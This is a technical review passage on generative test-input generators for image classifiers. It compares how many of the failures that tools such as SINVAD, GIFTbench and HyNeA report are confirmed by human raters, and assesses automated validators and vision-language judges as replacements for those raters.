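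DLFuzz adds only slight noise to a dataset image, so its images in Riccio and Tonella's data can serve as a rough substitute for unmodified ones. On MNIST, the two workers agreed about the validity of 99% of DLFuzz's images, so ordinary digits were probably easy for them. On house numbers they agreed on only 73%, and the figures for the other four tools were similar, from 68% to 76%. Much of that disagreement probably came from the photographs being small and blurry rather than from the tools' changes. This is uncertain because DLFuzz's images had all misled the classifier and may have come from unusually difficult photographs.

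A proper comparison would use three images for each test: a real image of the expected class, the generator's image before the search, and the image the search reported as a failure. If raters disagreed more about the second image than the first, that would suggest the generator introduces ambiguity, and a further rise for the third would suggest the search adds more. Different people should rate the last two, so that nobody recognises the original in the altered version.

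Collecting 50 answers for each of 300 images would cost about $113 before platform fees at the rate Peterson and colleagues paid, which was $1.50 for 200 answers. That rate came to only $6 an hour, but doubling it would still keep the total within the HyNeA study's budget of roughly $250 for human evaluation.

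## How many reported failures are genuine, and how many are ambiguous?

Riccio and Tonella published the first comparison of test generators in which people checked both the validity of the images and their labels. They collected reported failures from five tools. For MNIST and the SVHN house numbers, each tool supplied 100 images, all with the expected label "5". For ImageNet, four of the tools supplied 20 images each, all with the expected label "pizza". Every tool had the same quota and unlimited search time, so the tools differ only in how many of their images passed the check.

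### Valid digits that are no longer a 5

Two of the five tools, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations (the method of Dunn and colleagues), search a latent space. DLFuzz and DeepXplore change pixels. DeepXplore alters them more heavily, by changing the brightness or covering parts of the image. DeepJanus redraws digits as curves.

The table shows how many of the valid images kept their label. These counts are calculated from the percentages that Riccio and Tonella report.

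| | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINVAD | 56 of 96 (58%) | 6 of 67 (9%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Feature Perturbations | 50 of 93 (54%) | 28 of 61 (46%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| DLFuzz | 98 of 99 (99%) | 35 of 70 (50%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| DeepXplore | 69 of 75 (92%) | 41 of 52 (79%) | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| DeepJanus | 89 of 96 (93%) | 4 of 46 (9%) | not tested |

On MNIST, nearly all the images from the two latent-space tools, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, were readable digits, but only a little over half were still 5s. DeepXplore's brightness changes turned some digits almost completely white or black, so it had the fewest valid images, but the ones raters could read usually still showed a 5. It had 69 confirmed failures out of 100, compared with 56 for SINVAD and 50 for Feature Perturbations. A tester who checked only validity would have ranked DeepXplore last of the three instead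 of first.

SINVAD did much worse on SVHN. Both raters saw a digit in 67 of its images, but only six of these were still 5s. Riccio and Tonella conclude that SINVAD produced convincing house numbers of a different digit. They suspect it strays too far because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training.

The search may not cause all of the loss on SVHN. DLFuzz barely alters its photographs, yet raters agreed that the digit was a 5 in only half of those they considered valid, perhaps because many were hard to read from the start. Still, the rate for SINVAD was far lower, at 9%.

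SINVAD's 83% on ImageNet is five images out of six, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to almost 100%. Only five of SINVAD's 20 images were confirmed failures.

One digit and one food are a narrow basis for estimating a general rate. One extra stroke can turn a 5 into a 6, but other digits may be harder or easier to change, as Song and colleagues found with 1s and 8s.

### 1,819 reported failures from three kinds of generator

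The largest set of human checks comes from Maryam and colleagues. They ran the genetic algorithm described earlier with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on five tasks: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet classes teddy bear and pizza. For each combination of generative model and task, they searched from 100 seeds, once with a small starting step and once with a starting step ten times as large. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) later released this framework as a tool called GIFTbench.

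With the large step, the search reported a failure for 1,104 of the 1,108 usable seeds. The rate was this high for every classifier, although their accuracy ranged from 75% on ImageNet to 99.46% on MNIST. The number of reported failures is therefore of very little use for judging which classifier is good.

Maryam and colleagues list results separately for each generator and step size, so the totals below are sums of their figures.

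| | Reported | Confirmed | Valid, but label not kept | Invalid or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 338 | 103 (30%) | 100 (30%) | 135 (40%) |
| SVHN | 379 | 54 (14%) | 78 (21%) | 247 (65%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 351 | 84 (24%) | 89 (25%) | 178 (51%) |
| Teddy bear | 371 | 149 (40%) | 171 (46%) | 51 (14%) |
| Pizza | 380 | 244 (64%) | 105 (28%) | 31 (8%) |
| All | 1,819 | 634 (35%) | 543 (30%) | 642 (35%) |

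Raters confirmed about one in three reported failures. This overall figure depends on the choice of tasks, and the images are not independent because both step sizes used the same seeds. But the two latent-space tools in Riccio and Tonella's study had a similar rate, with 165 confirmed failures out of 440 (37.5%).

The reasons for rejection differ more between the studies. Loss of the label was by far the most common reason in Riccio and Tonella's study, where 178 of the 440 images were valid but had not kept their label. The raters agreed that another 26 were invalid and disagreed about the validity of 71. In the study by Maryam and colleagues, label loss accounted for 543 of the 1,185 unconfirmed failures, or 46%.

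The confirmed share varies widely between the five tasks, mostly because the share of valid images varies. Raters considered 92% of the pizza images valid but only 35% of the house numbers. Among valid images, the share that kept their label was 70% for pizza and between 41% and 51% for the other four tasks. Part of the gap in validity may come from the answer options. Raters of ImageNet pictures could choose "Another real-world object", which apparently counted as valid, while raters of house numbers had to find one of ten digits.

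Pizza was by far the easiest task and the only ImageNet class that Riccio and Tonella tested, so their high ImageNet figures may be too optimistic for other classes. With the diffusion model, Maryam and colleagues got 128 confirmed failures out of 144 for pizza (89%) but only 85 out of 173 for teddy bear (49%), although nearly all the images of both were valid. One possible but untested explanation is that the classifier relies on a pizza's surroundings, which a search can change without touching the pizza, whereas small changes to a teddy bear's shape soon turn it into some other toy or animal.

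The one-dimensional example predicted fewer genuine errors for more accurate classifiers. This fits the high shares of reported failures confirmed as genuine on ImageNet, where the classifier was least accurate. It doesn't explain why the share was lower on SVHN than on MNIST, even though the MNIST classifier was more accurate. The datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be a real test of the prediction.

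### An unconfirmed failure can still be an error

Suppose a search changes an image of a 9 into a clear 4, and the classifier labels it a 7. The expected label, 9, and the classifier's output are both wrong. Raters would not confirm the failure as reported because they see a 4, but a tester who replaced the expected label with theirs would find a genuine error.

Neither Riccio and Tonella nor Maryam and colleagues report how often the raters' class matched the classifier's prediction. If the two always matched outside the 634 confirmed failures, those failures would be the only genuine errors among the valid images. If they never matched, all 1,177 valid images would be errors. The genuine share of the 1,819 reported failures is therefore between 35% and 65%, setting aside the images whose validity the raters disputed and those that passed the check by luck.

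For digits, the number of genuine failures is probably near the lower end of the range, because a classifier with 99.46% accuracy should read most clear 4s correctly, wherever they come from. The ImageNet classifier gets a quarter of ordinary images wrong, so more of its unconfirmed failures may be real mistakes. The raters' existing answers are enough to check this, because raters named a class for each digit and, for ImageNet, could pick from the commonly predicted classes.

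### The ranking of generators changes

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) confirms that researchers usually rank generators by the number of failures. The next table shows what happens to that ranking when raters check the labels. Each cell gives the number of failures the search reported with the large step, followed by the number the raters confirmed.

| | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
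|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 → 36 | 96 → 42 | 87 → 12 |
| SVHN | 66 → 8 | 83 → 15 | 95 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 4 | 69 → 5 | 87 → 37 |
| Teddy bear | 14 → 9 | 85 → 23 | 87 → 46 |
| Pizza | 25 → 15 | 99 → 44 | 73 → 63 |

On MNIST, the GAN produced three and a half times as many confirmed failures as the diffusion model, although the three generators looked similar before the check. The diffusion model had seemed the most efficient, since its searches took 27 rounds on average, compared with 63 for the VAE and 107 for the GAN. On SVHN, the diffusion model ranked first before the check and last after it. For pizza, the GAN reported more failures than the diffusion model but had fewer confirmed.

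Including the small step, there are ten comparisons of the three generators. In four of them, the generator with the most reported failures is not the one with the most confirmed. In others the order stays the same but the gap changes enormously. On CIFAR-10 with the large step, the GAN reported about four fifths as many failures as the diffusion model but had only about a seventh as many confirmed. (Maryam and colleagues write that the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN here. Their own counts of 37 and 5 give a ratio of about seven, and 32 is the difference between them.)

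Because of these differences, raters must look at about seven reported failures from the diffusion model on MNIST to confirm one, compared with two or three from the GAN. The difference in computing time is even larger, because the diffusion model takes almost a second to make an image and the GAN takes less than a thousandth of a second. If each round generates 25 images one at a time, generating images for one confirmed failure takes about 78 minutes with the diffusion model and about four seconds with the GAN. On CIFAR-10, a tester might prefer the slower diffusion model, since raters must check nearly 14 GAN images for each confirmed failure.

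The best generator also depends on whether one compares the number of confirmed failures or their share. For teddy bears, the VAE had the highest confirmed share, nine of 14, but it started with only 14 usable seeds.

Maryam and colleagues recommend simple generators for simple datasets and diffusion models for complex ones. The counts of confirmed failures support this advice better than the counts of reported failures. The diffusion model has the fewest confirmed failures on MNIST and SVHN with the large step, and the most on the three photographic tasks.

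### Larger steps do not clearly make things worse

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that a search starting with larger steps loses more labels, though one would expect it to. From the small to the large step, validity rose in seven of the 15 combinations of generator and task and fell in eight. Label preservation also rose in seven and fell in eight.

They credit clamping and the class requests that the GAN and the diffusion model receive. The VAE receives no class request, and its label preservation fell on four of the five tasks when the step was larger. That fits their explanation, but some of those percentages are based on only a handful of images.

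A simpler explanation is that the step doubles in each stalled round. After four such rounds, a search that began with the small step is taking larger steps than the other search did at the start, so the final images may have ended up about equally far from their seeds. The two groups also come from different seeds. The four MNIST seeds on which the small-step search with the VAE succeeded, for example, were presumably already close to the decision boundary.

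SVHN may be an exception. The large step increased the number of reported failures by 80%, from 135 to 244, but 27 were confirmed each time, so a tester who relied on reported failures would have mistaken the increase for a gain. The drop in the confirmed share from 20% to 11% would be fairly unlikely by chance (p is about 0.02 if the images are treated as independent). But SVHN showed the most striking difference of the five tasks, so this p-value overstates the evidence.

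### One kind of generator, three searches

The pizza images suggest that the search affects how many failures survive the check as much as the generator does. Riccio and Tonella ran both SINVAD and Feature Perturbations with BigGAN, a large conditional GAN, and Maryam and colleagues used the same architecture for ImageNet.

| Search | Confirmed pizza failures |
|---|---|
| Feature Perturbations | 20 of 20 (100%) |
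| Genetic algorithm of Maryam and colleagues, both steps | 80 of 186 (43%) |
| SINVAD | 5 of 20 (25%) |

Feature Perturbations increases its changes slowly from zero, so it probably stops at an image that is still close to the original. The genetic algorithm takes larger steps when it gets stuck, but unlike SINVAD, it clamps the vector.

The comparison is rough because the two studies tested different, though related, classifiers, and because Riccio and Tonella's shorter list of answers made a pizza label more likely to be confirmed by chance. But this would have benefited SINVAD as much as Feature Perturbations, since the same study tested both.

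Results on MNIST vary just as much. With the large step, the confirmed share was 44% for the GAN, 36% for the VAE and 14% for the diffusion model. Merabishvili and colleagues also got 44% without truncation, while Song and colleagues got 87% and 89%. There is no typical confirmed share that a tester could use to correct an unchecked count.

### HyNeA changes the generator for each image

The newest of the three comparisons, *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, reports a much higher share of confirmed failures on ImageNet for its own tool, HyNeA.

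HyNeA first generates a picture of a class, such as a hen, with a diffusion model and checks that the classifier labels it correctly. It then freezes the diffusion model and attaches a trainable copy of some of its layers, which can adjust the intermediate results during denoising. The layers that connect the copy to the model start with all their weights at zero, so the copy has no effect at first. HyNeA generates the picture again and calculates L = ‖A − B‖ − ŷ_t + log Σ exp(ŷ_c), where A and B are the original and new pictures, ‖A − B‖ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences, ŷ_c is the classifier's raw output for class c before softmax, and t is the target, a wrong class. The first term penalises visible change, and the other two together fall as the classifier's probability for t rises. HyNeA works backwards through the classifier and all the denoising steps to find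 how each weight in the copy affects L, adjusts the weights, and repeats this until the prediction changes. It starts with a fresh copy for every picture. This takes about 17 to 25 classifier evaluations on average, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry, but it requires access to the classifier's internals.

The study used the 20 raters described earlier to compare HyNeA with Mimicry and the diffusion version of GIFTbench. The answer counts in the table are calculated.

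| | Images | Answers | Label preservation | "Unsure" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 20 | 200 | 0.79 | 5 (2.5%) |
| Mimicry | 20 | 200 | 0.29 | 15 (7.5%) |
| GIFTbench | 4 | 40 | 0.46 | 3 (7.5%) |

The study calculates label preservation over all images, including invalid ones. All of HyNeA's and GIFTbench's ImageNet images changed the classifier's prediction, so their label preservation figures correspond roughly to the confirmed share, not to what Riccio and Tonella call label preservation. Raters also found HyNeA's images more realistic, rating them 0.75 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for Mimicry and 0.44 for GIFTbench.

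HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is unlikely to be an accident, since it is large and rests on 20 images each, and Mimicry also did poorly on ImageNet in its own study. But HyNeA's developers are testing their own method. They replaced Mimicry's search goals with HyNeA's, which they consider fairer, though Mimicry may work less well with goals it was not designed for. They also used human ratings on ImageNet to examine HyNeA's learning rate before comparing the tools on the same task, and they describe no similar tuning for the other two. They do know the competing tools well, since the study's first author also developed Mimicry and two of his co-authors worked on GIFTbench.

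The GIFTbench figure is much weaker evidence. GIFTbench supports only two of the ten classes, pizza and teddy bear, so its average comes from four images, and a single image can move it by 25 percentage points. Maryam and colleagues had 317 failures from the same kind of generator on the same two classes, and their raters confirmed 67% of them. The HyNeA study named the class in its question, which should have made confirmation more likely, yet its result was lower. This may be because the study used newer classifiers, which could have required larger changes to the images, or because the four images were bad ones.

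The study reports p = 0.009 for HyNeA's advantage over GIFTbench in label preservation, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired values. With only four pairs, this test cannot give a p-value below 1/16, or about 0.06, even if HyNeA wins every time, so it must have been run on raters or single answers rather than images. The result shows that people preferred these particular HyNeA images to these four GIFTbench images. Showing which tool is better would require more images, however many raters took part.

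Besides a high confirmed share, testers also want failures that are relevant to how the classifier will be used. DLFuzz got 98 confirmed failures out of 100 on MNIST by adding slight noise to existing digits. Riccio and Tonella regard such failures as more relevant to security than to ordinary use, where this kind of noise rarely occurs. HyNeA's penalty on pixel differences likewise favours images close to the original, although HyNeA generates that original itself and can visibly change an object's appearance. To combine the advantages of generative models and pixel tools, Riccio and Tonella suggest generating new images, checking that they are valid, and then searching for failures with a pixel tool. Raters could confirm the labels before the pixel search, since slight noise seldom changes them.

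### Near-perfect labels in other recent studies

Tool developers now ask people to check labels more often than they used to. *XMutant* (2025) had assessors name the digit in generated images to measure validity and label preservation. *DILLEMA* (2025), which uses language and diffusion models to edit labelled photographs, reports that 299 of 300 edited ImageNet images kept their label.

This result is compatible with the low confirmed shares above because it measures something else. The 300 images were a random sample of everything the tool had produced, whether or not the classifier got them wrong. The other studies used only images whose prediction no longer matched the expected label, and images that have lost their label are heavily overrepresented in such a selection.

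As with wrongly drawn digits, rare label losses make up a larger share of the reported failures when the classifier makes few mistakes. ImageNet classifiers make many. If one fails on a quarter of the edited images, losing the label in one image in 300 can account for only about 1% of the reported failures, so most of *DILLEMA*'s failures on that dataset are probably genuine. The tool also edits the photographs without steering them step by step towards the decision boundary, which removes the main cause of lost labels. For its driving images, the study reports lower label preservation for pedestrians, at 84.6%, but this figure comes from only 13 usable answers.

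### How many were ambiguous?

None of these figures measures how many reported failures were ambiguous. In Maryam and colleagues' counts, ambiguous images could be in any of the three groups.

An image counts as valid even if its two raters name different classes. The 543 valid images that did not keep their label may therefore include images on which the raters disagreed, as well as clear examples of another class. The 634 confirmed failures may include ambiguous images that both raters happened to label the same way.

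The 642 remaining images include those that both raters rejected and those that only one rejected. The second group may be larger. In Riccio and Tonella's SVHN data, both raters rejected 70 images, and they disagreed on 134. If Maryam and colleagues' raters disagreed as often, most of the 247 SVHN images among the 642 were disputed. A disputed image might show a shape between two digits or a blurred digit that only one rater could read.

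The number of ambiguous images could vary widely. With the large step, 42 of the 67 valid images from the GAN on MNIST kept their label. This could happen with no ambiguous images, if 42 were clear examples of the requested digit and the other 25 were clear examples of other digits. If a split between raters counts against the expected label, the same result would be expected if all 67 were ambiguous, with 79% of people reading each image as the requested digit and 21% as some other digit. Two independent raters would then both choose the requested digit for 62% of the images (0.79 × 0.79), or about 42.

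The raters' individual answers would distinguish these two cases, because the two raters would never disagree in the first but would disagree on about a third of the images in the second. Maryam and colleagues have published their experimental data. If the data include each rater's answers, anyone could count the disagreements without recruiting new raters.

The HyNeA study had nine or 11 raters per image, so it could measure ambiguity better, but it reports only the share of "Unsure" answers. That share is small for all three tools, and for GIFTbench it represents only three answers. If an Unsure counted as half a Yes, the label preservation scores imply about 155 Yes, 40 No and 5 Unsure answers for HyNeA. Everyone could have rejected the same four images and accepted nearly all the rest, which would mean four clear changes of class and hardly any ambiguous images. Alternatively, about two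 in ten raters could have rejected each image, which would make all 20 somewhat ambiguous. The "Unsure" share would be 2.5% in both cases.

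## Can an automatic check replace the raters?

Collecting human answers takes time and money, so researchers have built automated validators, programs that accept or reject generated images. To replace raters fully, a validator would have to detect both images that have changed class and images that show nothing recognisable. The two validators that Riccio and Tonella tested, DAIV and SelfOracle, check only whether an image resembles the classifier's training data.

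### Rejecting images that an autoencoder cannot rebuild

Both validators use a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. A VAE usually rebuilds familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a large difference between an image and its rebuilt copy suggests that the image is unlike the training data.

DAIV comes from Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. Its decoder outputs a mean and a variance for each pixel, and an image scores well if it is probable under these values. To choose the threshold, the tester needs a second dataset whose images have the same size but show different things, such as Fashion-MNIST for a digit classifier. The tester scores both datasets, tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure,

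F = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of accepted images that are digits and R is the share of digits that the validator accepts. This gives a threshold that separates digits from pictures of clothing. Nothing in the procedure checks whether it also separates digits from malformed digits.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle to detect when a self-driving car was entering conditions unlike those in its training. SelfOracle measures error as the average squared difference between the pixels of an image and those of its copy. To set a threshold without a second dataset, it fits a gamma distribution, a curve for quantities that are always positive, to the errors on the training images. The tester then chooses what share of ordinary images the validator may wrongly reject. In the paper's driving example, the mean error is 0.038, and allowing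 1% false alarms puts the threshold at about 0.065. Riccio and Tonella allowed only 0.01%, which would raise the threshold to about 0.086 in that example. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more strange images pass.

### Agreement with people

Riccio and Tonella compared the validators with the human raters on images where both raters agreed about validity. The validators matched the raters 78% of the time on average, and SelfOracle did better than DAIV. But the raters accepted most of these images, so a program that accepted everything would have averaged 88% agreement.

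The next table, calculated from the study's counts, separates the images both raters rejected from those both accepted. It lists DeepJanus's house numbers separately because their results differ from the rest.

| | Rejected by both raters | DAIV also rejected | SelfOracle also rejected | Accepted by both raters | DAIV rejected | SelfOracle rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19 | 0 | 0 | 459 | 138 | 60 |
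| SVHN, DeepJanus | 30 | 30 | 29 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| SVHN, other tools | 40 | 10 | 0 | 250 | 32 | 1 |
| ImageNet | 6 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

The validators rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's black-and-white outlines, including the 46 that people could read. People rejected 65 of the other images. DAIV also rejected ten of those 65, while SelfOracle rejected none.

On MNIST, the validators were often wrong in both directions. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people could read and accepted all 18 that they could not, perhaps because an almost uniformly white or black image is easy to rebuild. DAIV rejected 59 of DLFuzz's 99 readable digits. MNIST backgrounds are completely black, so faint noise there makes an image unfamiliar to the VAE, though people ignore it. (For SelfOracle, the study gives inconsistent figures for DLFuzz, with 85 of 100 images accepted in one place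 and at least 99 in another.)

This also casts doubt on an earlier estimate. Dola and colleagues reported that on average 42% of the images from three test generators, including DLFuzz, were invalid, but they used their VAE rather than human raters to judge validity.

Both validators accepted every ImageNet image, including all 20 from SINVAD. The raters agreed about the validity of ten of those 20, and accepted only six of the ten. Riccio and Tonella explain that a VAE trained on such varied photographs learns edges and textures that let it rebuild almost any image, even a meaningless patchwork. DAIV's second dataset, celebrity photographs, did not help because the VAE could also rebuild many of the faces.

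### A familiar image can have the wrong label

Neither validator uses the expected label, so better reconstruction would not show whether an image still matches it. A clear 6 gets the same score whether the tester expected a 6 or a 5. Both validators accepted all 67 of SINVAD's readable house-number images, though only six still showed a 5.

SelfOracle accepted all 440 images from the two latent-space tools, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, so filtering with it would have left their share of confirmed failures at 37.5%. This is unsurprising because the tools generate images with models trained on the same kind of data as the validator. Maryam and colleagues excluded such validators from their own study because these validators don't check whether an image's label is preserved.

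An image between two classes can also be common enough to pass a validator. Suppose a validator could measure exactly how common each image is. In the one-dimensional example, with class A centred on −2 and class B on 2, people split evenly at z = 0. That image is about a quarter as common as one at the centre of A, but still more common than an ordinary A with z below −3.6. A threshold strict enough to reject it would also reject about 5% of all ordinary images, all of them clearly an A or a B. At SelfOracle's 0.01% limit, the halfway image would pass easily. Reconstruction error is a cruder measure and may score some ambiguous images differently, but it was not designed to find them.

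### Using the tested classifier as a filter

A tester might try to remove ambiguous images from the reported failures by applying the seed filter of Merabishvili and colleagues and keeping only those on which the classifier strongly favours one class.

The filter's effect depends on the classifier. With the ideal classifier in the one-dimensional example, a search from A reaches a score of 0.9 for B at z = 0.55, where only 10% of people still see an A. The filter removes the images that divide people and keeps those that have clearly become a B, so every remaining failure is a false alarm. If the scores of the poor classifier, whose boundary is at z = −1, follow the same curve shifted by one, it gives B a score of 0.9 at z = −0.45. There, 86% of people still see an A, so the filter keeps genuine errors. To interpret the result, the tester would need to know how good the classifier is, which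 is what the test was meant to measure.

*GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) has the same circularity. Its tool, ORBIT, has no correct answers to guide its search, so it uses checks on the tested network, such as how the network responds when the image is flipped or noise is added. These checks can expose an unstable answer, but a network that makes the same mistake every time would pass them.

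A high classifier score also does not show that people find an image clear. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* measures human disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1 and compares it with the scores of eight classifiers. Keeping only the CIFAR-10H images with an average top score above 0.95 removed 16% of them, but mean disagreement fell only from 0.075 to 0.057. Recalibrating the scores may help a little. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) judges confidence on CIFAR-10H against the full range of human answers. After recalibration with majority labels, confidence is still off by four to five percentage points on average, and methods that allow for ambiguity reduce this to below two. But a tester cannot tell from an error averaged over many images which ones people disagree on.

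### Asking other classifiers

A tester can avoid some of the circularity by having other classifiers vote on the label. Classifiers label ordinary photographs very accurately. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, all eight classifiers agreed on the class of 5,044 CIFAR-10H images that people had not labelled unanimously, and they were wrong about only eight of these images.

The classifiers are much worse at detecting ambiguity. They disagreed with each other on only 21.6% of the CIFAR-10H images that divided people. That figure somewhat understates their ability, since an image counted as divisive if even one of about 51 people dissented. On FER+, a dataset of facial expressions with at most ten raters per image, the classifiers disagreed on 53.5% of the divisive images. The rank correlation between their average uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.36 on CIFAR-10H and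 0.57 on FER+. The FER+ classifiers learned from majority votes, which might account for some of the difference, though the tasks are also very different.

Images from a search are probably harder for a panel of classifiers than these unaltered ones. If the panel was trained on the same data as the tested classifier, its members may share the error the search found and outvote a correct expected label. In one of their tests, Duan and colleagues avoid choosing a label by counting any disagreement between two classifiers as a fault. But two classifiers can disagree about a shape between a 4 and a 9 without either being wrong.

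### Similarity to the seed

Other filters measure how much an image differs from the one it was made from. Pixel distance adds up the squared differences in pixel values. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images. Merabishvili and colleagues set limits of 0.95 for SSIM and 0.2 for pixel distance.

These limits did not keep the labels intact. Without truncation, two annotators rejected 14 of the 25 MNIST images that met the limits. Two digits can differ by a short stroke that covers few pixels. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change is at most 0.16, so a limit of 0.2 on this change would let the new 5 through. Conversely, moving a whole digit sideways changes many pixels but not the class.

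A distance in a pretrained vision model, like the drift that Duan and colleagues report, is less sensitive to such shifts. A filter based on it still lets ambiguous images through, because a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 can be close to both. If the seed is ambiguous, the filter tends to keep images that are just as ambiguous.

### Pulling latent codes toward their average

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried to avoid bad images in the first place, by using truncation to move each latent code w toward the average code w̄:

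w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), where 0 < ψ ≤ 1.

At ψ = 1 the code is unchanged, and at ψ = 0.6 its distance from the average is 60% of what it was. Lower values of ψ usually give more realistic images with less variety.

For each value of ψ, they mixed the codes of two classes until the classifier's prediction changed, and collected 25 of the resulting images per dataset. The table shows how many the annotators accepted. Diversity is the average distance between accepted images, measured with a pretrained network.

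| | ψ = 1 | ψ = 0.6 | ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accepted | 11 | 20 | 17 |
| MNIST, diversity | 0.194 | 0.152 | 0.143 |
| Fashion-MNIST, accepted | 23 | 24 | 25 |
| Fashion-MNIST, diversity | 0.240 | 0.166 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10, accepted | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, diversity | 0.424 | 0.383 | 0.338 |

At ψ = 0.6, diversity was 22% lower on MNIST and 10% lower on CIFAR-10 than without truncation. The MNIST increase from 11 to 20 accepted images would be fairly unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.02 if the images are independent), but 0.6 was the best of six values, which weakens this evidence. The CIFAR-10 increase from 13 to 17 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.4).

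The annotators judged the label as well as plausibility, but they could only answer yes or no for the source class. An annotator might well accept a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 as a poorly written 4, with no way to record that it could equally be a 9. The two annotators also discussed their disagreements until they agreed, which removed the best evidence of ambiguity. Truncation seems to produce more acceptable digits, but the study cannot show whether fewer of them are ambiguous.

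A simpler search in the same study lowers ψ from 1 until the prediction changes. The annotators accepted 19 of its 25 MNIST images. Because this search doesn't mix in another class, it might produce fewer in-between shapes. Individual answers from more raters would show whether it does.

### A validator that asks for help

In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) combine 13 measures of the difference between an original image and its altered version, including SSIM, pixel distance, features from pretrained networks and VAE error. Their tool, HiL-TV, uses a form of active learning. It first trains a small classifier on image pairs that people have marked as valid or invalid. It then labels the pairs the classifier is confident about, sends a batch of the others to a person, retrains on the answers and repeats until every pair is labelled.

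One of their datasets tests label preservation directly. It contains 1,574 pairs made by changing CIFAR-10 photographs, for example by adding frost or altering the contrast, and a pair is valid if people gave both images the same label. The only labels were "car" and "not car", so a pair would still count as valid if the change made a cat look like a dog.

When people checked 19.5% of these pairs, HiL-TV's accuracy was at most 90.8%, compared with 80.7% for a program that called every pair valid. People had to check 48.8% of the pairs for HiL-TV to reach 96% accuracy, and 82.1% for it to reach 99%. HiL-TV's figures count every pair that people checked as correct, so at the 96% setting it was wrong on about 8% of the pairs that people did not check.

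For the same amount of human work, HiL-TV was considerably more accurate than a threshold on VAE error alone. Some of this advantage may come from how Ghobari and colleagues ran the comparison. HiL-TV sent uncertain pairs to a person, which removed them from the test set, while the other methods were tested on a random selection.

The study does not show how HiL-TV handles ambiguous images. Ghobari and colleagues' other dataset consists of photographs of power lines in simulated bad weather, and they removed the roughly 13% on which two labellers disagreed. For CIFAR-10, they used only the majority answer for each image, and the people answering had at most 200 milliseconds per image. Frost and contrast changes also rarely turn one object into another, whereas a latent-space search can. Still, giving the doubtful cases to people is more sensible than forcing a program to decide all of them,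 provided that the program flags the same images that people find doubtful.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question as input. Unlike DAIV and SelfOracle, it can give an answer that contradicts the expected label, because it can name the class it finds.

Early results were poor. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025), five models rated how well generated pictures matched their prompts. Their ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.43 to 0.56, compared with 0.91 between two groups of people. Those models are now old, and the prompts described relations between objects, which are harder to judge than the identity of a digit.

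*EquiSteer* (2026) reports much better agreement between GPT-4o, one of those five models, and human annotators on the simpler task of sorting generated faces into classes. GPT-4o and the annotators could both answer "uncertain". For gender and eyeglasses, GPT-4o matched the annotators on at least 97.8% of the images. For race, which had five classes, two annotators agreed with each other on only about 79% or 80% of the images, depending on the image generator. GPT-4o agreed with one of them on about 95% and with the other on 83% to 86%.

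This is good evidence that GPT-4o can replace a single annotator on that task. It does not show that GPT-4o can detect ambiguity, because when two annotators give different answers, its one answer can match at most one of them. (For one of the two generators, the three agreement rates for race are slightly too high to be possible on a single set of images. Some comparisons must have left out images that others included, and if those were the "uncertain" ones, the rates are least informative about the images that matter most here.)

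The wording of the question also affects a model's answers. *Pristine Models* (2026) found that a judge was more likely to say yes when asked whether one named category was present. The study therefore gives the judge all the categories at once and tells it to select only those with clear visual evidence. A tester who asks "Is this a 9?" would probably confirm too many failures. The drawback of the stricter prompt is that, for an ambiguous digit, the judge may select neither 4 nor 9 if it finds no clear evidence for either.

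*(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on one answer. It showed models the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal, and found that small rotations changed how strongly the models favoured "duck" or "rabbit". A judge that answers "duck" may therefore have given "rabbit" almost the same probability. The study could detect these changes because it recorded the probabilities of the possible next words, not only the final answer.

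None of these studies tested a judge on images that a search had moved across a classifier's decision boundary. Wei and colleagues have already collected human answers for nearly 20,000 images made near such boundaries. A tester could show a judge the same images with all ten digits as options, record the probability it gives each digit, and compare it with the share of people who chose that digit. With only about six human answers per image, the comparison would be imprecise for any single image, but it could show whether the judge is less certain when people disagree.

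## What can an input without a single right label be used for?

A tester can use a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 to check whether the system around the classifier recognises a doubtful image and passes it to a person. The expected result is a warning, so the tester doesn't need to know which digit is right. The same image can't prove that the classifier misread a digit, because it has no single right label.

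Weiss and colleagues give the example of software that detects a type of cancer in ultrasound images. If an image shows an implant that was rare in the training data, a doctor can still label it reliably. If the image doesn't contain enough information for a definite diagnosis, the software should report a probability so that the patient can decide about further tests. If the image isn't an ultrasound at all, the software should reject it.

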